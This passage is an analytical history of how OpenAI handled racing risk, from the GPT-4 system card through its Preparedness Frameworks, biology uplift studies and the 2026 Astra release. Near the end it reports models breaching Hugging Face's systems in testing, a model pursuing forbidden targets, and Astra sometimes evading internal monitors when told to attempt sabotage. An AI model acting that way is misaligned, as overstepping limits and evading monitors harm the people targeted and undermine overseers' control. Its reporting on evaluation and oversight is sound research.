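# OpenAI on acceleration risk: the GPT-4 system card and later disclosures

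## What the GPT-4 system card said about acceleration, and what it left out (2023)

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4, a large language model that can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. It also published a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and the developer's tests and safeguards. The *GPT-4 System Card* covers twelve kinds of risk. Most of them concern what the model might do or help a user to do, such as inventing facts or drafting a phishing email. The "Acceleration" entry concerns the effect of the release on other AI developers.

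The worry is familiar from other industries. AI developers compete for customers, investors and researchers. When one of them releases a markedly better product, the others risk losing all three unless they respond quickly, and managers can shorten safety testing without making the product visibly worse. Each company might prefer that everyone test for longer but still shorten its own tests because it expects its rivals to do the same. People in the field use the term "racing dynamics" when developers move faster or take less care because they fear that rivals will get ahead.

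OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, warns that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that outperforms people at most paid work) could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The commitment would typically apply when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. The GPT-4 system card quotes this clause in a footnote to its section on acceleration. The clause had little bearing on GPT-4, because it applies when another project is ahead of OpenAI and close to AGI, and in March 2023 OpenAI was ahead. It doesn't address how a leading developer should decide whether to release a model.

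Concern inside OpenAI about an AI race also predates GPT-4. Former policy adviser Page Hedley had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation of April 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly responded by suggesting that the company get world powers to bid against one another for its technology. OpenAI calls that description "ridiculous" and says no such plan was ever taken seriously.

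### The forecasting exercise

Section 2.12 of the card, on acceleration, is three paragraphs long. OpenAI defined acceleration risk there as the danger that racing dynamics will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten AI timelines. Lower standards mean less testing or weaker safeguards. Bad norms spread when a careless practice, such as launching first and testing later, becomes standard across the industry. Shorter timelines mean that powerful systems arrive sooner, which leaves less time for research on controlling them. These can happen separately. For example, a rival could rush a chatbot through its safety review without bringing AGI any closer, and a surge of investment could speed up AGI even if every company kept its testing intact.

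OpenAI recruited "expert forecasters" to find out how launching GPT-4 might add to this risk. They were experts in the sense that they had a measured record of accuracy in forecasting competitions, and they did not need special knowledge of the AI industry. Entrants in these competitions assign probabilities to possible events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores 0.04 on that question.

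OpenAI asked these forecasters to predict how changes to the deployment would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. It gave three examples of features to vary: the timing of the release, the communications strategy and the method of commercialisation. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, and OpenAI named two of them:

- delaying GPT-4 by a further six months
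- publicising it more quietly than OpenAI had publicised GPT-3, its model of 2020

OpenAI then qualified the point about publicity. It wrote that recent deployments had taught it that a quiet launch may do little to limit acceleration, particularly when the release makes novel capabilities easily accessible. It did not name the deployments, but ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. OpenAI had released it on 30 November 2022 as a low-key "research preview", and it became a sensation within days. OpenAI therefore gave a reason in the card to doubt that quieter publicity would help much, but no similar reason to doubt that a delay would.

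In a separate evaluation of international stability, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's effect abroad would most likely come through greater demand for competitors' products in other countries. This is a commercial route, and fairly mild compared with the usual talk of an arms race. People see GPT-4 and want something like it, and local firms supply it. OpenAI also reported a "lengthy list" of structural factors that can speed things up and named four: government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, the passing of unwritten know-how between scientists, and existing export control agreements. The last is surprising, since governments adopt export controls to slow others down. OpenAI presumably meant that a country cut off from foreign technology builds its own, but it did not explain the mechanism. It ended the section by calling its approach to forecasting acceleration "still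 experimental".

### What is missing

A good deal, for a reader who wants to judge the decision to launch:

- who the forecasters were, how many took part, and when they made their predictions
- their probabilities, and how much acceleration they expected either measure to prevent
- the indicators they were predicting
- the rest of the "several things" that would have helped, and any result at all on commercialisation
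- the method behind the study of international stability
- a reason for launching in March instead of waiting until September

OpenAI gave much more detail elsewhere in the system card. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. It named the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, described the tasks ARC set, and listed the limits of ARC's access. OpenAI gave no such details about acceleration. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a developer can count toxic outputs but not races it may have started. But a forecast does include numbers, which OpenAI could have reported.

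Those numbers bear directly on the decision. Take some indicator *I*, say, that a large rival shortens its safety review within a year. The forecast benefit of waiting is then

P(*I* if GPT-4 launches in March) − P(*I* if GPT-4 launches in September).

Suppose the forecasters had put the probability of acceleration at 60% for a March launch and 55% for a September one. Waiting would have lowered the risk by five percentage points, and OpenAI could reasonably have decided that other things mattered more. If the figures had been 60% and 20%, launching in March would have needed a strong defence. Both pairs of figures are invented, but either would fit the sentence OpenAI published. Publishing the real probabilities would have let outsiders check the March forecast, though no one can ever check the September one because OpenAI launched in March.

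The missing date matters too. If the forecasters worked before ChatGPT came out, they were predicting the effects of GPT-4 on an industry that was still fairly calm but no longer was by March 2023.

The card did not directly explain the timing, but a later part described the launch in general terms as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. That remark could support a case for the timing, because real use exposes faults that testers miss, and a delay achieves less if rivals release similar models in the meantime. The forecasters had also predicted only that waiting would reduce acceleration, and had not advised OpenAI to wait. OpenAI did not make this case, and it had no published rule for weighing such a forecast. Its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities, came nine months later.

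### Eight months or six

In the copy of the GPT-4 system card now on its website, OpenAI called acceleration risk "one of the reasons" it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refining the model before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the card at the end. The report's first version, dated 15 March 2023, had "eight months" in the same sentence, and readers quoted that figure in online discussions of the launch. A revised version has "six months" and a new footnote, in which OpenAI added that some safety work had begun before those six months, such as tests on earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during its development).

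The exact day of the change is hard to determine. The revised report with the shorter figure lacks a passage about DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator of autumn 2023, that the website copy contains. OpenAI therefore seems to have introduced the shorter figure in an earlier round of edits, after 15 March 2023.

The dates fit six months better than eight. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the card, and went on sale on 14 March 2023, between six and a half and seven and a half months later. The interval reaches eight months only if August and March both count as full months. Six months fits within it with a few weeks to spare, and the footnote accounts for work outside it. The edit appears only to correct loose counting.

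OpenAI called its worry about racing "one of the reasons" for the time it spent before releasing GPT-4, but did not say how much of that time the worry accounted for. In the same months, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe the model, trained it to refuse harmful requests, worked on its tendency to invent facts and built systems to detect misuse. A company would do much of this anyway to make a product it could sell. To work out how long OpenAI delayed the release to avoid acceleration, one would need to know when GPT-4 was otherwise ready, and OpenAI gave no such date. OpenAI ran internal adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, which suggests that it was not holding back a finished model.

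Six more months could also have given ARC time to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. OpenAI wrote that both were needed before anyone could reliably judge the launched model's abilities in this area. ARC never had access to the final version, which had improved in some of the respects that limited earlier versions, such as problem-solving and the length of text the model could handle at once.

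While OpenAI was holding back GPT-4, partly out of concern about setting off a race, it launched ChatGPT, which did more than any other product to set one off.

### Rivals racing, and AI speeding up AI

The card also describes a second kind of acceleration, which is easy to confuse with racing. In the section on economic impacts, OpenAI wrote that AI could plausibly speed up technological development in general, "especially the development of better AI systems". A model could help its developer build the next one faster, even if no rival reacts. OpenAI referred readers to the acceleration section for discussion of this possibility, but that section covers racing and the factors behind it, and comes closest to the subject with the phrase "accelerated AI timelines".

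Elsewhere, the card describes modest gains from using GPT-4 in OpenAI's own safety work. During training, OpenAI used GPT-4 to grade the model's own answers, rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. It also had the model find and rewrite facts it had invented, which produced new training data. Finally, it used GPT-4 to help write content policies and label examples for the classifiers that detect misuse, which OpenAI said let it build classifiers for new areas faster.

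The distinction matters because the forecasters' remedies address only racing. Launching later or more quietly gives competitors less to react to, but it would not stop OpenAI's staff from using an unreleased model to build its successor. A longer wait might even widen the company's private lead.

OpenAI did withhold details of how GPT-4 works, which is another possible way to slow rivals. The technical report leaves out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Rivals that cannot copy GPT-4's methods may take longer to catch up, so the omission could reduce acceleration. It also protects OpenAI's commercial advantage. Because either motive could explain the omission, it is not evidence for one over the other. OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to outside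 parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### How competitors reacted

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, examined how well the system card worked as a message. It was published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Toner was also a member of OpenAI's board. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that would lose the sender money, reputation or political standing if it failed to follow through. Governments use them to make promises believable, and the paper asks whether AI companies can do the same. Publishing a system card is one of its examples, which makes sense because a company that documents its own product's failures gives its critics evidence to use against it.

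The CSET paper judged that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks had received the card well, but that it had been less successful as a broader sign that OpenAI took safety seriously, because the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a weaker model that its business customers already used widely, and had not published safety testing in comparable detail. The launch nonetheless created a sense of urgency at the large technology companies. According to the paper, competitors tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews, and Google created a fast-track "green lane" to release products sooner.

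Other accounts from the time also describe this urgency. O'Brien (2023), in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, described Google's chase by 1 February, six weeks before GPT-4's release. At the start of March, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, quoted a report that ChatGPT had "upended the work of numerous groups" inside Google, and noted that the Chinese company Baidu had announced a chatbot. OpenAI expected rival products to appear in other countries, but this was already happening before GPT-4 was released.

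The "green lane" is the most direct evidence of the first part of acceleration risk, the decline in safety standards, but it is not conclusive. A faster review may be a worse one or may just involve less waiting, and a change of procedure does not show that any particular product was released with a fault the old procedure would have caught. The evidence also concerns ChatGPT, not GPT-4. It is about releasing products and has no bearing on whether publishing risk findings makes rivals hurry. If anything, the order of events suggests that it doesn't, because the rush began with a launch that had no detailed system card, months before OpenAI published the one for GPT-4.

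GPT-4's effect on a race already in progress is harder to determine. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists other releases from the week of its launch, including a new medical model and developer tools from Google, the chatbot Claude from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and ChatGLM, a Chinese-English chatbot from Tsinghua University in Beijing. None of these can have been a response to GPT-4, since such systems take more than a few days to build, but they show how many developers were ready to release. This could count for or against the forecasters' prediction. Holding back the strongest model until September might have eased the pressure on all of them, or they might have carried on because ChatGPT had already shown them the market.

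ChatGPT supports OpenAI's remark about quiet publicity. The launch was modest and the underlying model was not new, but anyone with a web browser could now use it for free. This suggests that how a company sells or gives away a model may matter more for racing than how loudly it announces it. The missing result on commercialisation is therefore the one readers would most want to see.

The CSET paper compares OpenAI's conduct with Anthropic's. Anthropic delayed Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and gave up possible revenue. The paper interprets the delay as a costly signal, and as a willingness to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The lost revenue made the signal more believable than a document. But the delay had little visible effect on the race, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway and Claude followed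 within four months. OpenAI's forecasters had predicted a benefit in a somewhat different case, where the leading company delays, but OpenAI did not try this.

Axios (2023) noted media reports that Toner's paper had been one source of tension between OpenAI's board and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after staff protested.

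## From effects on rivals to tests of dangerous capabilities (December 2023 to 2024)

On 18 December 2023, a month after Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI published a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers catastrophic risk, meaning anything that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Under it, OpenAI would test its models for dangerous abilities in four categories:

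- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion
- autonomy, such as copying itself to other computers or doing AI research unaided

A model could score low, medium, high or critical in each. For the weapons category the levels worked like this:

| Level | What the model can do | If it still scores this after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help about as much as textbooks and search engines | OpenAI may release it |
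| Medium | Meaningfully help existing experts to create a known threat | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Help an expert to develop a new threat, or someone with basic training to create one | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Help an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone to create a known one, or do the full technical work without people | OpenAI may do neither, apart from work that makes it safer |

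OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards, and the second score determined what OpenAI could do with the model. It could therefore still sell a model that first scored high if refusals, monitoring or restricted access lowered the score to medium. A high score before safeguards also required OpenAI to tighten its security against theft. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still listed the limit on further development among its commitments.

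A Preparedness team would run the tests and report monthly to a Safety Advisory Group, which would recommend what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designated, would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI's leadership appointed the advisory group and could act without it, so the main check depended on the board being willing to overrule the chief executive, who had just survived an attempt to remove him.

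In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) was glad the policy existed and thought it better than he had expected. He also found it vague in places and thought the critical thresholds were too high. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative".

### Where racing went

The framework doesn't mention racing or how a release affects competitors. A footnote describes an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, but this would not require a rival company. OpenAI planned yearly safety drills, partly to see how it would withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture". Those pressures presumably include competition, though the drills concern only OpenAI's own behaviour. OpenAI also encouraged other developers to adopt similar policies, which might stop standards from falling if enough of them did.

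In March 2023, OpenAI asked how releasing GPT-4 would affect other developers. Nine months later, it was asking what a model could do, either alone or when used by an attacker. The second question is much easier to answer, because a developer can test a model before releasing it, repeat the test on the next one and let outsiders check the work, but can only forecast how rivals will react.

But the two questions can have very different answers. ChatGPT, built on an older model, would probably have passed the framework's tests easily, yet it led competitors to rush their safety reviews. A company could follow the framework fully and still release such a product at any time. OpenAI could have added racing later, since the framework allowed new categories of risk, but under the 2023 version nobody was responsible for considering it.

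### The biology study

On 31 January 2024 OpenAI published a detailed example of the new approach, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The study measured uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with existing resources such as the internet. OpenAI ran it with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

The researchers recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, they randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and nearly all finished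 in time.

The students used the ordinary GPT-4, which often refuses dangerous requests, while the experts used a research-only version that answered them. OpenAI restricted this version to people it had vetted, who used it at a secure site after handing over their phones.

An expert from Gryphon graded each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the necessary details) and innovation. A second expert confirmed the scores and a model checked them again. The human graders did not know which participants had used GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants to rate each task's difficulty.

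| Average gain with GPT-4 (points) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty. It concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

The table doesn't establish that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners, because the two groups used different versions. Students spent some of their time trying to get around refusals, which occurred in about 10% of their conversations and 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. The completeness scores have a separate problem, because models write at length and people don't always record everything they find.

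### What 25 people per group can detect

A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. How large it must be depends on the number of participants and on how much their scores vary. Assume, for illustration, that scores on a task have a standard deviation of 2 points, so that most fall within 2 points of the average. The uncertainty in the difference between two groups of 25, known as its standard error, is then

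2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57 points.

OpenAI used one-sided t-tests, which test only for better performance in the GPT-4 group. At the usual 5% level, an observed gap is significant if it is at least about 1.68 standard errors, or 0.95 points. The true gap would have to be about 1.4 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

OpenAI then set a stricter standard using a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This accounts for the few "significant" results that someone who runs many tests will get by luck. OpenAI tested every measure for every task in both groups. It did not give the total number of tests, but five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%. The observed gap on a single task would then have to reach about 1.85 points to be significant, and the true gap would have to be about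 2.3 points for an 80% chance of detection. On these assumptions, reliably detecting a gain of 0.88 points would take about 65 people per group without the correction and more than 160 with it.

OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect "only very large effect sizes". The company had limited the number of participants partly because of cost and partly because every participant learns something about creating biological threats.

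### The dispute over the statistics

In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple comparisons. This is plausible, because averaging five tasks for each person greatly reduces the noise. If we again assume a standard deviation, this time 1.5 points for the experts' averages, a gain of 0.71 would be significant, and the experts gained 0.88. OpenAI didn't specify which group it meant, but the students' gain of 0.25 would be significant only if their averages hardly varied.

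Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, drew attention to this footnote in February 2024. He argued that the study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, so a correction designed for searching through many possible effects was inappropriate and had hidden a worrying result. He also pointed out that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, especially with 25 people per group.

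Marcus was right about the main comparison. OpenAI could have named total accuracy as its primary measure in advance, tested it once, and applied the correction to everything else. But it looked at dozens of comparisons, and reporting those without correction would have been worse.

Some of his other evidence is weaker. He noted that more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and likened this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to have better biologists, all five comparisons would tend to favour GPT-4. He also highlighted the formulation task, where four of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and one of 25 without. With only five such scores in total, chance would produce a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time.

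Marcus complained too that OpenAI had not named its statistical test. The appendix now on OpenAI's website does name it.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the broader point. It wrote that standard methods guard against false alarms, but that in an early-warning test a missed danger may do far more harm. It also said it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Some readers took a simpler message from the study. One forum post summarising it was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* on the viability of bioterrorism attacks, although its author later added a note about Marcus's criticism.

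The correction mattered less for OpenAI's own rules, because a definite benefit to experts would fit the framework's medium level, at which OpenAI could still release a model. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI called the study a possible "tripwire" without deciding beforehand how large a gain would trigger it.

### RAND's teams and a trial in the laboratory

RAND, an American research institute, had published a similar study days earlier. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three people planned a fictional attack over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Experts rated the plans on a 9-point scale. The chatbot teams scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan reached the "satisfactory"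 range.

With so few teams, this is even weaker evidence of no effect than OpenAI's result. One of the chatbots also refused many questions, a problem OpenAI's experts did not have. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. Walsh (2024), reviewing both studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought each may have overstated its conclusion, because they tested planning or finding information rather than creating a threat.

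In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced the next step, a laboratory study with OpenAI of whether GPT-4o, a newer model that could also handle images and speech, helped experts with safe, standard procedures. Later that year, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that the work was under way.

A different group, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), ran the largest published laboratory test. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,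 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and those judging the results did not know who had used AI.

That measure was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them, which is not a significant difference. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

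This trial was much larger but also had too little data. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded, helped fund the trial. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

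*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice, so the disappointing results of 2025 can't be attributed entirely to the participants' lack of practical skill. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

Other researchers think the lack of such skill was never much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue this from their own laboratory experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated person. Their evidence is the quality of the models' answers, though, and the novices in the 2025 trial had newer models and mostly failed. The trial is better evidence about novices using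 the models of its time, but it gives little reassurance about experts or about novices using today's models.

### What a published test gives away

Publishing a study like OpenAI's could help someone who wants to do harm. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for harm that can come from spreading true information. To reduce this risk, OpenAI based each task on a different process and biological agent, so that the answers would not together give instructions for any one weapon. Participants had to pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI also withheld the task list and the grading rubrics, which are close to an answer key.

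OpenAI did publish the method, the results and one sample task, with examples of what the graders looked for. The method is of little use to an attacker, and the version of GPT-4 that the experts used was never sold to the public. The sample task is harder to justify, because a harmless example would have explained the grading just as well. OpenAI also reported that dangerous protocols had been easier to find online than it expected. This could encourage someone to look for them, but governments and publishers need to know it, and OpenAI added that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

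There is no publicly documented case of anyone using the study as a guide to causing harm. In March 2024 Walsh wrote that there had been no reported case of biological misuse involving AI. This is only modest reassurance, since a person planning an attack has good reason to hide what they read. The known users are other evaluators. Hong and colleagues cite the study as earlier work, and the Los Alamos project built on it.

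Later tests have relied more on harmless substitutes, as the Los Alamos project and the 2025 trial did. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI published in November 2026, in which the model had to modify three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory. Developers can describe such tests fairly openly, but they have to argue that skill with the substitute carries over to the dangerous equivalent.

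Withholding details may also protect less than it did in 2024. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, a test of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology software when its makers have released only part of the information. AISI warns that success would undermine the protection that partial release offers. A capable model might likewise reconstruct parts of a withheld rubric from a published method and an example.

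## The competitor clause and the first models to reach the thresholds (2025 to 2026)

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a second version of its framework, which again addressed competitors in its written safety policy. The 2023 version had covered only what OpenAI's own models could do. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

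Most of the document is still about capabilities. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work, and set two thresholds in each of three "tracked categories":

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without people |
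| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or invents and runs new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

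A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release and protection against theft during development. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models, so its rule in all three categories was to "halt further development" until it had.

OpenAI now had thresholds for AI speeding up AI research, which it had mentioned only in passing in the GPT-4 card, but none for racing between companies. It tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Measurable" means that a capability test can detect the risk, and no test of a model can show how rivals will respond to its release.

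OpenAI removed persuasion under the same criteria. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would deal with them through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also "deprioritized" the safety drills that were partly meant to show how it would hold up under business pressure.

### The competitor clause

OpenAI's case for the clause rests on marginal risk, the danger that its own model adds to what already exists. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack in some year is 2%, and that one capable model without safeguards would raise it to 10%. If only OpenAI has such a model, its safeguards prevent eight percentage points of risk. If a rival has already released one, the chance is near 10% whatever OpenAI does, and its safeguards achieve much less while still obstructing legitimate users. (The figures are invented.)

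OpenAI set four conditions on any adjustment, which it summarised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It must:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed
- acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

The 2023 card treated falling standards among rivals as a harm that OpenAI's own release might cause, and the forecasters' main remedy was for OpenAI to wait. The clause takes a rival's low standards as given and allows OpenAI to respond by lowering its own. Each position is reasonable on its own, but if a launch by OpenAI pushed a rival into a careless release, nothing in the clause would prevent OpenAI from using that release to justify weaker safeguards.

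OpenAI says the fourth condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It requires OpenAI to remain more careful than the least careful developer, but doesn't specify by how much. If every company adopted the same clause, the least careful one would largely determine how far the rest could relax their safeguards. The third condition is stronger because it rules out any relaxation that would noticeably raise the total risk. OpenAI makes that assessment itself, though it has to share information to support its claim of being more protective.

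Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, warned in response to the new version that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Besides his objections about competition, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the framework covered only dangers that OpenAI could name and measure in advance. He also did not believe that layers of ordinary safeguards would be enough for models at High, let alone Critical.

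Sam Coggins and colleagues made a more legalistic criticism in a 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They examined what the framework requires, encourages or merely allows, and concluded that it leaves the chief executive free to deploy very dangerous systems. The wording supports this conclusion, since the chief executive still has the final say, "including accepting any residual risks", and needs no approval from the Safety Advisory Group or the board. The paper is better evidence of what the framework promises than of what OpenAI does, because a company can apply safeguards that its policy doesn't guarantee.

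OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It would have to announce any use, and its 2026 posts about Astra, the model that tested the framework hardest, describe only additional safeguards. Rivals can still affect its decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not require itself to acknowledge that step publicly. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make a release look more acceptable without anyone invoking the clause.

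### The first High models

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. The first model it treated as High was ChatGPT agent, released that July, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It treated uncertain evidence more cautiously here than in the 2024 biology study, which had no threshold for action.

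OpenAI also sells approved organisations controlled access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. Much of what makes such a model useful to a drug developer would also help an attacker, so OpenAI's safeguard is to limit who can use it.

Cybersecurity followed the same course. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its models' success rate on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. It first treated a model that way in February 2026, with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, and seven months later it had a model at Critical.

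### Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

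A separate event had already slowed OpenAI's training. In July the company had disclosed that other OpenAI models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI did smaller runs and gathered evidence that the models behaved as intended.

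OpenAI also said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference is the computation a model does when it runs). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as "a fifth of the machine", which is too high because the 20% applies only to the monitored inference. If that inference takes up half of a company's computing, the monitoring adds about 10% to the total, which is still a substantial recurring use of compute.

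On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that the large run had restarted on 28 August, ten days after the company reported the hold. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

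OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited group of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing demonstration attacks, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers could use the model for such work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Automated monitors can also stop a task that looks unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

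The safety results were mixed. In a test of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test prompted by the Hugging Face breach, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials and Astra in none. But Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

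### Whether OpenAI kept to its own rules

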